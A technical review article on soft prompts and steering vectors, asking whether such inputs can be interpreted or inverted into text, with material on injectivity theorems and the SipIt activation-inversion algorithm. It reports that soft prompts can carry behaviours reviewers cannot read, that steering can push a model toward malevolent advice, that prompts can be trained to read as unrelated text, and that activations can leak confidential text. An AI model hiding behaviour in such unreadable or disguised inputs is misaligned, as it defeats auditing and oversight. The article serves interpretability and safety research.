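# Soft prompts and other inputs no text can produce: whether they can be interpreted and turned back into text

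## What is a soft prompt, and what would it mean to turn one into text?

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, from a handful to a few hundred, placed before a language model's ordinary input to make it do a particular job, such as classifying film reviews or keeping its answers short. Training finds the numbers in those vectors by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. A soft prompt serves the same purpose as a written instruction but contains no words. Hugging Face, whose PEFT library is a standard tool for training soft prompts, says their drawback is that people cannot read them, because the vectors do not match the embedding of any real word.

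Soft prompts are the best-known example of inputs that a model can process but no text can produce. Turning such an input into text could mean finding words that put the model in the same internal state, make it behave the same way, or only describe correctly what the input does. Whether this is possible depends on which of these the words have to do.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a vector stored as one row of a table called the embedding matrix. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, each embedding is a list of 2,560 numbers (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026), so a ten-token sentence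 enters the first layer as a grid of ten by 2,560 numbers.

Each layer takes the vectors at all positions and computes new ones, and through a mechanism called attention it mixes information from other positions into each. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. At the top, the model converts the activation at the last position into one score per vocabulary entry and the scores into probabilities for the next token. In symbols, with $E$ for the embedding matrix, $d$ for the width, $L$ for the number of layers and $\theta$ for the model's weights:

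$$x_i \;\to\; E[x_i]\in\mathbb{R}^d \;\to\; h_i^{(1)},\dots,h_i^{(L)} \;\to\; p_\theta(\,\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Only the lookup ties this computation to text. The layers accept any list of vectors of the right width, whether or not those vectors came from the matrix. Some software for running models accepts such vectors from users. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how to submit vectors in place of text and notes that the model is not limited to the embeddings of its own vocabulary. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* explains that text passes through the tokenizer and the embedding layer, while vectors supplied by the user bypass both. Since the vocabulary is finite and the space of possible vectors is continuous, nearly every point in that space corresponds to no token.

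### Prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, gave the training procedure its simplest form. It starts from a labelled dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs $(x,y)$, where $x$ might be a film review and $y$ the word "positive". The experimenter picks a length $n$ and creates $n$ free vectors $p_1,\dots,p_n$, each as wide as an embedding. For every example the program looks up the embeddings of $x$ and places the free vectors in front of them:

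$$[\,p_1,\dots,p_n,\;E[x_1],\dots,E[x_m]\,]$$

The frozen model processes this sequence like any other, and the loss measures how little probability it gives to the correct output, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_1,\dots,p_n)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid p_1,\dots,p_n,\,x,\,y_{<t}\big)$$

Backpropagation then works out how a small change in each free vector would change the loss. The program moves the free vectors a step in the direction that lowers it, and leaves $\theta$ alone:

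$$p_i \leftarrow p_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Lester and colleagues repeated this for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, with an optimizer that refines the plain update above. They used a step size of 0.3, which is large for model training. Lester and Constant (2022) say in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* that the large value mattered for good results. The free vectors can start as random numbers, as the embeddings of common words, or as the embeddings of the answer labels. Starting from the labels worked best on smaller models, but the choice made no difference on the largest. The loss has no term that keeps the vectors at or near the embedding of a word, wherever they start.

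In 2021 the usual way to adapt a model was to retrain all its weights, which left the user with a full copy of the model for every task. Written prompts avoided the copies but were less accurate. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a few worked examples in its prompt scored 71.8, against 89.3 for a fully retrained T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for T5 models of five sizes. On the small models the prompts fell well short of full retraining, but the gap shrank as the models grew and was gone at 11 billion parameters. This result made the method popular. The default prompt had 100 vectors, and the largest model has over 20,000 times as many weights as that prompt has numbers. A prompt of five vectors for T5-XXL has 20,480 numbers. Using more than 20 vectors helped only marginally,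 and the largest model did well with a single one.

Soft prompts have stayed in that size range. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, train prompts of 20 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The tasks, however, have become harder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, took pairs of models, one before and one after reinforcement learning improved it at mathematics, programming or multi-step computer tasks, and trained 256 vectors to make the earlier model imitate the later one. The prompts recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22 of 23 settings. That figure is somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues chose some checkpoints by their scores on the same benchmarks, but 256 vectors can evidently encode much more than an instruction to sort reviews.

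Unlike other lightweight ways of adapting a model, prompt tuning changes the network's input and leaves the function it computes unchanged. Adapters, for example, alter that function by inserting small trainable layers between the frozen ones. A soft prompt sits where a written instruction would, so it is natural to ask which instruction it corresponds to.

### Other inputs that match no text

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training only its embedding, in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. The new word then appears in ordinary sentences, such as "Give me a ___ answer".

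Models that process images turn them into vectors of the same kind. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 cuts an image into 4,096 patches and pools their representations into 256 vectors. It then projects these vectors to the language model's width and inserts them in the prompt.

A third source is the model's own next-token probabilities. A model normally picks one next token and feeds its embedding back in. *Soft Thinking* (2025) instead feeds back an average of many token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, $\sum_v \pi(v)\,E[v]$, where $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $E[v]$ is its embedding. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) notes that this average corresponds to no single token.

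*Coconut*, the method from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), uses the last layer's activation directly as the next input vector instead of choosing a token from the vocabulary.

Steering vectors differ from soft prompts, although papers often discuss the two together. To steer a model, an experimenter adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations at a chosen layer $\ell$: $h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)}+\alpha v$. The vector takes up no position in the sequence. It shifts what the model has already computed from the text, and only the layers above $\ell$ process the result. A soft prompt enters at the input, passes through every layer, and affects the rest of the sequence only as far as other positions attend to it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025)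 cite as an advantage of learned words that they require no change to the model's forward pass, whereas steering does. For a steering vector, the question is therefore whether any text would lead the model to compute the shifted activations by itself.

### Three meanings of "turning it into text"

Suppose someone trains 20 vectors on questions paired with brief answers, so that a model that usually writes several paragraphs replies in two or three sentences. Hewitt and colleagues did nearly this with a single vector, the embedding of a made-up word. Their training answers averaged 90 words, compared with almost 790 for the model's own answers. What text are the 20 vectors equivalent to?

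In the strictest sense, turning a soft prompt into text means finding a textual preimage, a text that makes the model compute exactly the same vectors as the soft prompt does. "Please be brief" would qualify only if every activation after it, through the user's question and the reply, exactly matched the corresponding activation after the soft prompt. For the inputs themselves to match, each of the soft prompt's 20 vectors would have to be identical to some row of the embedding matrix. Whether two different inputs could still produce the same activations in higher layers depends on the function that the layers compute.

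A behavioural equivalent has to match only what comes out. The standard yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another, which is zero when they are identical. Write $P$ for the soft prompt and $s$ for a candidate text. Then $s$ is a behavioural equivalent on a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid P,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,x,y_{<t})\big)\le\varepsilon$$

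on average over the positions $t$ of the reply. The definition leaves two choices open, the inputs and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and a great deal hangs on both. "Answer in at most three sentences" may match the soft prompt closely on everyday questions and then diverge from it when a user requests a computer program. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, also consider a looser comparison, in which two prompts count as alike if they do equally well on the task. By that standard a text could pass because it shortens answers by the same amount, even if the answers themselves are different. Nor does a behavioural equivalent have to make sense to a person. Hewitt and colleagues found that requesting a "lack" answer shortens a model's replies, though no dictionary would suggest it.

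A verbalization is a text that describes what the soft prompt does, such as "This makes the model answer briefly." It doesn't have to work as a prompt itself. It is faithful if it is true of the vectors and more than a plausible guess, but it can be true and still leave out something important. If the brief training answers also happened to omit all safety warnings, the 20 vectors may well suppress warnings too, and a reader wouldn't learn this from the description. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, state that their method produces descriptions, not replacements for the soft prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues aim for a text that can serve as both. They have a second model describe a soft prompt, then test the description by running it as a prompt.

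A correct description of a soft prompt can be nearly useless as a substitute for it. Zhang and colleagues examined one of their mathematics prompts and found that it worked mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. That description is a good verbalization. But written instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2.1% of the KL gap between the weaker model and the stronger one it was imitating, while the soft prompt closed 86.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put into words. Their experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because they tried a few handwritten instructions and did not search for the best possible text.

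A textual preimage would also be a behavioural equivalent, because identical activations give identical outputs. But a behavioural equivalent need not be a preimage, and neither has to describe anything. So a proof that no preimage exists would not rule out finding a behavioural equivalent or a description.

### Why anyone wants the answer

A soft prompt is a small file that someone can train, pass on and attach to a model without being able to read what it does. A reviewer can see when a written instruction tells the model to flatter the user or ignore a safety rule, but 256 vectors appear only as a table of numbers. Zhang and colleagues propose libraries of soft prompts that users can combine at will. They acknowledge in their impact statement that compact modules make it easier to distribute behaviours that need safety evaluation, and that freezing the model does not guarantee that it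 keeps its safety properties once a prompt is attached. They checked only refusal behaviour, on one set of test requests.

Soft prompts can also cause trouble by accident. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which certain words happen to go with certain labels. Words linked to those accidental patterns appeared in the descriptions they obtained of the prompts, and prompts whose descriptions contained them tended to produce predictions biased in the same direction. A faithful verbalization is enough for this kind of audit.

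Someone who wants to move a learned skill to another model needs a behavioural equivalent in text, because a soft prompt works only with the model it was trained on, while text works with any model. Patel and colleagues also hope that, if soft prompts outperform the prompts people write, a readable version might teach people to write better ones. Whether a textual preimage exists matters for testing, because if none exists, the soft prompt puts the model into a state that no text-only test can reach.

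Some users don't want anyone to recover the text. NVIDIA recommends sending vectors instead of words to keep confidential material from the server that runs the model. This gives little protection when the vectors are plain token embeddings from an open model, because anyone with the embedding matrix can match each vector to its row and recover the exact tokens. The same lookup fails on a soft prompt because its vectors don't match any row.

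## Can any text put the model into the same internal state?

Text almost certainly cannot put the model into exactly the same internal state as a trained soft prompt. No text can produce the soft prompt's vectors at the input, because they match no row of the embedding matrix. But some text, perhaps a much longer one, might lead the model to the same activations later, when it processes the user's question and writes the reply. Two recent sets of theorems, one about ordinary text and the other about steering vectors, bear on that possibility, and their reasoning carries over to soft prompts with some changes.

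### Spelling out a vector is not producing it

Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so the choice of one token conveys about 17 bits. Each of its embeddings consists of 4,096 numbers, which usually take up 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. Dividing one by the other gives the length of text that can specify any stored vector exactly:

$$\frac{4096\times 16}{\log_2 128{,}256}\approx 3{,}862 \text{ tokens}$$

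A soft prompt of 20 vectors would take about 77,000 tokens. The model can process up to 131,072 tokens at once (its context window), so even that would fit.

A soft prompt can always be described exactly by writing out its numbers, but giving the model that text does not reproduce the soft prompt's effect. The model computes activations for the digits, and no part of the network converts a written number into an entry of an input vector.

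Counting nearly proves that no text reproduces a given activation at a single input position, since there are only 128,256 tokens but $2^{65{,}536}$ vectors that the computer can store. This argument fails at later positions because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Llama's context window has room for more than $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ different texts, far more than there are storable vectors. Going further requires knowing how the model maps texts to activations.

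### Why two texts almost never share an activation

A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from a text $s$ to $r(s;\theta)$, the final-layer activation at its last position in a model with weights $\theta$, is almost surely injective. This holds even though many parts of the model are not injective. Layer normalization, for example, rescales each vector and so discards its original length. More precisely, with probability one over the random weights at the start of training, $r(s;\theta)\neq r(s';\theta)$ for every pair of different texts that fit into the context window, and this remains so after any finite number of training steps.

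The proof depends on real-analyticity. A function is real-analytic if, around every point, it equals its Taylor series, the infinite polynomial built from its derivatives at that point. Sums, products, exponentials and division by something that never reaches zero are all real-analytic, and so is any combination of them. A transformer is such a combination if its activation function is smooth, as the widely used GELU is. The activation $r$ is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights. It is also real-analytic in the input vectors, which will matter for soft prompts.

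A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, $x^2+y^2-1$ is zero only on a circle, which has no area, so a point picked at random in the plane lands on it with probability zero. By contrast, $\max(0,x)$, which is not real-analytic, is zero on half the number line.

Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between the activations of two texts:

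$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The texts collide exactly where $h$ is zero. To show that $h$ is not zero everywhere, we need only one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different final activations. If the texts differ in their last token or their length, the weights of all the layers can be set to zero. Each layer then passes its input on unchanged, so the final activation is the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position. The embeddings and position vectors can be chosen so that this sum differs between the two texts. If the texts differ only earlier on, a single attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first place where they differ, which carries the difference to the end. In both cases $h$ is not zero everywhere, so the set of weights that make these two texts collide has zero volume. There are finitely many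 pairs of texts within the context window, so the set of weights that make at least one pair collide also has zero volume. Standard initialization draws the weights from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, so they fall in this set with probability zero.

The probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps. Each step is the map $\theta\mapsto\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, which is again a real-analytic function. Except on a set of measure zero, it is locally invertible, so it can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten it to zero volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after each step, and the probability that they land in the set where collisions occur is zero.

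Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, repeats the argument for each layer separately and points out where it may not apply to real models. The proof treats weights as real numbers of unlimited precision, and the part about training does not cover common practices such as clipping large gradients or updating the weights in low precision.

Nikolaou and colleagues also assume that the model has a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Gemma instead encode position inside the attention mechanism, by rotating the vectors it compares. For this kind of model, one can construct a collision by hand. Suppose the model processes the one-token text "a" and the two-token text "a a" with nothing before them. At the second position, attention averages two identical values and returns that same value, so the last activation is the same for both texts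 in every layer, whatever the weights. The start-of-text marker that Llama and Gemma place before every text removes this collision. Von Strauss's version of the theorem allows for such cases, since it holds that at each layer the model is either non-injective for all weights or injective for almost all of them.

Both papers looked for collisions in trained models. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, program code and a mixed corpus, compared the last activations of all pairs (about 5 billion), and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest activations were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten texts whose activations were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave more than 343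 billion pairs, none of which collided. The tests support the theorem, but they cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts and prove nothing about the rest.

### Recovering a text from its activations

Each text produces different activations, so in principle one can recover the text from its activations. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which relies on the fact that in these models the activation at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

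Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden text is "a b". The algorithm has the activations at both positions from a chosen layer. It runs the model on each token alone and compares the results with the activation at the first position. Only "a" matches. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the results with the activation at the second position. Only "a b" matches. For a text of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens, this takes at most $T\,|\mathcal{V}|$ trials, whereas trying every possible text would take $|\mathcal{V}|^T$. In practice, the algorithm uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

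On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, SipIt exactly recovered all 100 texts of 20 tokens each. Ten of the texts were random strings of tokens. It took 28 seconds per text on average, compared with more than an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits, it recovered 50 texts of ten tokens each and had to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Anyone who obtains a model's activations for a confidential text can therefore recover the text, even from layers deeper than the input embeddings. SipIt needs the activation at every position. In theory, the last activation alone determines the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the text from it to future work.

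SipIt can also test whether activations came from text. If no token matches at some position, no text of that length produced them.

### Steered activations

Injectivity means that no two texts produce the same activation. Surjectivity, a separate property, means that every activation comes from at least one text. The mapping from texts to activations is clearly not surjective, because only finitely many texts fit into a context window, while activations range over a continuous space. Most points in that space come from no text. Whether a particular intervention produces an activation that some text could also produce remains an open question.

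Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) answer this question for steering vectors in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They consider steering one layer at every position with a vector $v$ of strength $\lambda$, and prove three theorems, each for a less random choice of $v$ than the one before.

Under Theorem 4.2, a steering vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely moves the activation at every position of every text to a value that no text produces at any position without steering. The proof again uses a squared distance that is real-analytic, this time in the weights and the steering vector together. A simpler argument also works. Before the vector is added, the activation at the steered layer depends only on the tokens, so the steered activation can equal another text's activation only if $\lambda v$ equals the difference between two activations that texts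 produce. There are only finitely many such differences, so a random vector almost surely matches none of them.

Steering vectors used in practice are computed from the model's activations rather than drawn at random. The usual recipe averages the activations over a set of texts that show the desired trait and over another set that do not, then subtracts one average from the other. The resulting vector depends on the same weights as the activations it is added to, but Theorem 4.4 shows that the sum still almost surely does not match the activations any text produces. The difference of the two averages is a real-analytic function of the weights, so, as before, it is enough to exhibit one setting of the weights with no match.

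Mishra and colleagues have to assume that each set contains at least two texts, that the texts are not all the same length, and that no set has the same token at the same position in all its texts. They consider these conditions realistic, but the last is doubtful for chat models, because chat software usually puts the same markers at the start and end of every prompt. A marker shared by both sets should matter little, since it tends to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, but the theorem as stated does not cover this case.

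Theorem 4.5 covers the case where an experimenter chooses $v$ to cause a collision. This is easy to do at one position by computing the activations of two texts and using the difference as $v$. At the next position, the steered activation almost surely differs from the other text's again. A text that reproduced the whole steered computation would have to match it at every position, and each further match has probability zero.

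Mishra and colleagues also ran SipIt on steered activations in three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with at most about a billion parameters. One of their steering vectors shifts a model towards a malevolent persona. Llama 3.2 1B normally answers a question about how to get ahead quickly in a career with advice to set goals and build skills. With the vector added, its advice is not to waste time on mediocre people and not to hesitate to sabotage others. SipIt recovered the original questions from the unsteered activations, but it failed at the first token on the steered ones for every question and every model.

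They then dropped the requirement of a match and took, at each position, the token whose activation was closest to the steered one. In most cases the resulting text was the original question, word for word, rather than a cynical version of it. In the rest, it differed from the original at only a few positions. Given this text, the model returned its ordinary answer. Stronger steering did not bring other tokens closer.

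Geometry probably explains this. Let $r_a$ be the unsteered activation of the actual token $a$ and $r_b$ that of some candidate $b$ at the same position. The squared distance from the steered activation to the candidate is

$$\lVert r_a+\lambda v-r_b\rVert^2=\lVert r_a-r_b\rVert^2+\lambda^2\lVert v\rVert^2+2\lambda\,v\cdot(r_a-r_b)$$

The middle term is the same for all candidates. If $v$ is nearly at right angles to the differences between tokens, as directions in a space of thousands of dimensions often are, the last term is small. The nearest candidate is then the actual token, however large $\lambda$ becomes, and this text leaves out the part of the activation that changed the model's behaviour.

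The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorems that no text at all would match the steered activation. SipIt only searches texts of the same length as the original, and at the first position it compares the steered activation with what single tokens produce. It doesn't test longer texts, such as one with a few sentences of instructions before the question.

### From steering vectors to soft prompts

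Mishra and colleagues note that their claim does not extend to soft prompts, which might reach a steered activation that no text can. One can use the same mathematics to ask whether text can reach the internal state a soft prompt produces. The argument below is an inference from the analyticity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, not one of their results.

Take a particular trained model and a particular question from a user. Let $G(P)$ be the activation at the last token of the question when the soft prompt $P$ comes before it, and let $R(s)$ be the activation at that token when the text $s$ comes before it instead. The text matches the soft prompt at this position when

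$$g_s(P)=\lVert G(P)-R(s)\rVert^2=0$$

Since activations are real-analytic functions of the input vectors, $g_s$ is a real-analytic function of the $n\times d$ numbers in the soft prompt. If it were zero everywhere, all soft prompts would produce the same activation. Two soft prompts that produce different activations are enough to rule this out for every text. So for each text, the soft prompts that produce its activation form a set of measure zero. Only finitely many texts fit into the context window, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. A soft prompt drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore almost surely produces an activation that no text produces. The argument requires neither random weights nor injectivity, so it applies to any given downloaded model with a smooth activation function.

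A set of measure zero can still be very large. A soft prompt of 20 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B has 81,920 numbers, and matching one activation imposes 4,096 conditions on them. For each text whose activation such a prompt can match, the prompts that produce that activation typically form a surface of 77,824 dimensions. The embeddings of an ordinary 20-token text lie on one of these surfaces, and the text itself is their preimage.

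The inference is less secure for a trained soft prompt, because it is not a random draw. If training starts from random numbers and uses plain gradient descent, the argument about training steps still works with a small change. A step $P\mapsto P-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(P)$ could flatten regions of prompt space only if the determinant of $I-\eta\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(P)$ were zero for every $P$. At any one $P$, this determinant is a polynomial in the step size $\eta$ and equals 1 when $\eta$ is zero, so it can be zero for at most $n\times d$ step sizes. With any other step size, the soft prompt keeps a continuous distribution, and the probability of matching a text's activation stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

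If training starts from the embeddings of real words, however, the starting point is not a continuous random draw, and the model's weights, the training data and the order of the examples determine the finished prompt. To prove that no text puts the model into the same internal state, one would have to treat the finished prompt as a function of the weights and find one setting of the weights for which no text matches it, as Mishra and colleagues did for the difference of two averages. This is much harder when the function is the result of 30,000 training steps with a more elaborate optimizer.

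Someone can also train a soft prompt to imitate the outputs that a long written instruction produces. The loss is lowest where the outputs agree exactly, so gradient descent moves the soft prompt towards the kind of match that a random draw would miss. After finitely many steps, the match will normally be close but not exact. For most trained prompts, training doesn't push them towards any particular text, so an exact match would be very unlikely, though this is a strong expectation rather than a theorem.

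### Many soft prompts share one activation

Injectivity does not carry over to soft prompts. The proof for text depends on there being finitely many texts, but a soft prompt can vary continuously. For a fixed continuation, the map from soft prompts to the activation at the last position takes $n\times d$ numbers to $d$ numbers. When $n$ is at least 2, no continuous map between these spaces can be one-to-one. The simplest case is a map from two numbers to one. Temperature around the equator shows why such a map can't be one-to-one: at any moment, some two opposite points have the same temperature, because the difference between opposite points changes sign halfway round and so must be zero somewhere. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends this to higher dimensions.

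Different soft prompts can therefore lead to the same last activation, even though a text input can be uniquely identified from its last activation. Someone who had only the shared activation could not tell which soft prompt had produced it, however much computing power they had. The two soft prompts would still not be interchangeable, because the model attends to all earlier positions as it writes its reply, including those the soft prompt occupies, where the two can differ.

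### Exact matches and near matches

All these results concern exact equality between real numbers, but computers store rounded ones. Each of the finitely many storable values has a nonzero probability, so the measure-zero argument does not strictly apply. Strict injectivity also fails, because there are already more possible texts of 3,863 tokens than vectors that Llama 3.1 8B can store in 16-bit numbers. At least two of these texts must therefore share the stored activation at their last position. No one has found such a pair in tests, and further tests are unlikely to turn one up because there are so many possible texts.

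Even with rounding, a rough count suggests that a text is unlikely to match a soft prompt at every position and layer, as a textual preimage must. Counting can't rule out a match at a single position and layer. But Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so its activations at one position take up about 2.1 million bits, and the longest text that fits into the context window carries only about 2.2 million. For a question and reply totaling a hundred tokens, the text would have to match about 210 million bits. The count is rough because it treats the bits as independent, which they aren't, but the gap is wide.

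Coarser rounding can bring activations closer to merging, depending on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to eight and four bits and found no collisions. The smallest distance between activations in the final layer actually grew. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models on 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at eight bits, but at four bits a small number of texts collided, mostly in the deeper layers.

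Von Strauss also gives a condition under which rounding is safe. If the two closest activations in a set of texts are a distance $m$ apart, any disturbance that moves each activation by less than $m/2$ keeps them all distinct. Rounding every coordinate to a grid with spacing $\delta$ meets this condition when

$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues measured was 0.620, so the spacing can be at most about 0.0097. In the first layer, the smallest distance was 0.001, so the spacing has to be below 0.000016. Both limits hold only for the sampled texts, and a closer pair outside the sample would lower them.

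Mishra and colleagues leave rounding out of their theorems, but they saw the same pattern when they repeated the steering test on one model with its weights rounded to four bits. They also leave open how close a text can come to a steered activation, which matters more in practice. Even if the distance is never zero, it could be as small as 0.0000001. Because the model is a continuous function, a text that came close enough at every relevant position would produce nearly the same next-token probabilities.

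A model can behave the same way even when its internal states are not close. In GPT-2, the last step before the next-token scores is a layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate of the final activation changes the activation but not the output. Two inputs can also lead to quite different activations and still make the same next token the most probable. Mishra and colleagues prove theorems about activations, so their caption's claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" goes further than their proofs. A written instruction to answer like a ruthless careerist might well produce similar advice through different activations, and they acknowledge elsewhere that prompts can be just as effective as steering without resembling it internally.

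The theorems' argument does not apply to behavioural equivalents, which only have to match a soft prompt's outputs to within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the embeddings of an ordinary text are changed very slightly, the outputs also change very slightly, so every soft prompt in a small region around those embeddings stays within the tolerance. That region has volume, so a soft prompt can land in it with a probability above zero. The only way to find out whether a given trained soft prompt lies in such a region is to search for a matching text.

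## Why do the words nearest to a soft prompt fail to explain it?

The fastest way to look for a matching text is to replace each vector of the soft prompt with the token whose embedding is closest to it. This procedure, called nearest-word projection, takes one table lookup per vector and always returns a text, but that text is usually a poor guide to what the soft prompt does. The lookup discards the difference between each vector and the closest embedding, and that difference can produce the soft prompt's entire effect.

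### Three tokens in two dimensions

Papers on soft prompts measure closeness by the dot product, by cosine similarity or by ordinary distance. For a soft prompt vector $p$, the three versions pick the tokens

$$\arg\max_v\; p\cdot E[v],\qquad \arg\max_v\;\frac{p\cdot E[v]}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert E[v]\rVert},\qquad \arg\min_v\;\lVert p-E[v]\rVert$$

Cosine similarity compares only directions, while the dot product also gives higher scores to tokens with long embeddings. Suppose a model has two-number embeddings and a vocabulary of three tokens: "good" at (2, 0), "film" at (0, 2) and "London" at (4, 3). Training has produced the vector $p=(2,\,0.5)$.

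| Token | Dot product with $p$ | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 4.0 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| film | 1.0 | 0.24 | 2.50 |
| London | 9.5 | 0.92 | 3.20 |

The word nearest to $p$ is "good" by cosine or distance, but "London" by the dot product, whose embedding is two and a half times as long as that of "good". Even the exact embedding of "good" has a higher dot product with "London" (8) than with itself (4).

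Many other vectors would give the same reading as $p$. The token nearest to "good" is "film", 2.83 away. Any vector less than half that distance from "good" is closer to "good" than to any other token, so it reads as "good". Infinitely many vectors, filling a disc around "good", therefore share one reading. Under cosine similarity the region is a wedge that extends outwards forever, because length makes no difference. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proves that every token has such a region under any measure that satisfies the ordinary rules of distance. The dot product doesn't satisfy them, and under it a token may have no region at all. For example, a fourth token at (2, 1.6), inside the triangle formed by the other three, would never have the highest score.

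We can write any soft prompt vector as $p=E[w]+r$, where $w$ is its nearest word and $r$ is the remainder. Here $r$ is (0, 0.5). The projection keeps $w$ and drops $r$, but the model processes $E[w]+r$.

### Neighbours that look meaningful

The words nearest to a trained soft prompt sometimes make sense. Lester and colleagues listed the five tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each vector and found that they were usually related. The tokens nearest to one vector were "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and those nearest to another were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors had no such clusters. The task's answer labels were also among the nearest tokens, even when training had started from random numbers. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of them on nature or science, words such as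 "science" and "engineering" appeared often.

However, the nearest words did not form an intelligible instruction when read in order. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same neighbours. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may simply prime the model for a subject area, in which case the neighbours would be useful hints about the topic. But Patel and colleagues state that the whole gain in performance disappears when they put the nearest words in front of the input instead of the vectors.

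The clusters are also weaker evidence than they look, because in the default set-up of Lester and colleagues, the vectors start at the embeddings of answer labels and common words. A vector that started at "technology" and moved only a little would still have "technological" as a neighbour, whatever it had learned. Lester and colleagues found that labels used as starting points tended to remain among the neighbours after training. But labels also appear near vectors that started at random, so the nearest words do sometimes contain a trace of the task.

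### Soft prompts trained to read as something else

Khashabi and colleagues asked how far the reading and the function of a soft prompt can come apart. Their waywardness hypothesis holds for any task, any model and any prompt length $n$. It claims that for every text $s$ of $n$ tokens, however irrelevant, there is a soft prompt $\tilde P$ that reads as $s$ and still does the task almost as well as the best soft prompt $P^*$ of the same length:

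$$\big|\mathcal{L}(\tilde P)-\mathcal{L}(P^*)\big|<\Delta\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{proj}(\tilde P)=s$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on test data and $\Delta$ is a small number. To find such prompts, they added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}'(P)=\mathcal{L}(P)+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert p_i-E[s_i]\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards the prompt for doing the task, and the second penalizes the distance between each vector and the embedding of the corresponding word in $s$. With $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary prompt tuning. A very large $\gamma$ keeps the vectors close to the word embeddings but ruins the accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues chose $\gamma=0.01$ for all tasks.

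Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. The model had to sort film reviews into two grades (SST-2) or five (SST-5), sort news by topic (AG News), tell subjective from objective sentences (Subj) and identify the type of answer a question requires (TREC). The 62 target texts were unrelated to these tasks. Thirty-two were instructions for other tasks, and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. Each run started from the embeddings of the target text and took 2,000 steps. For comparison, they trained a second prompt from the same starting point without the distance term.

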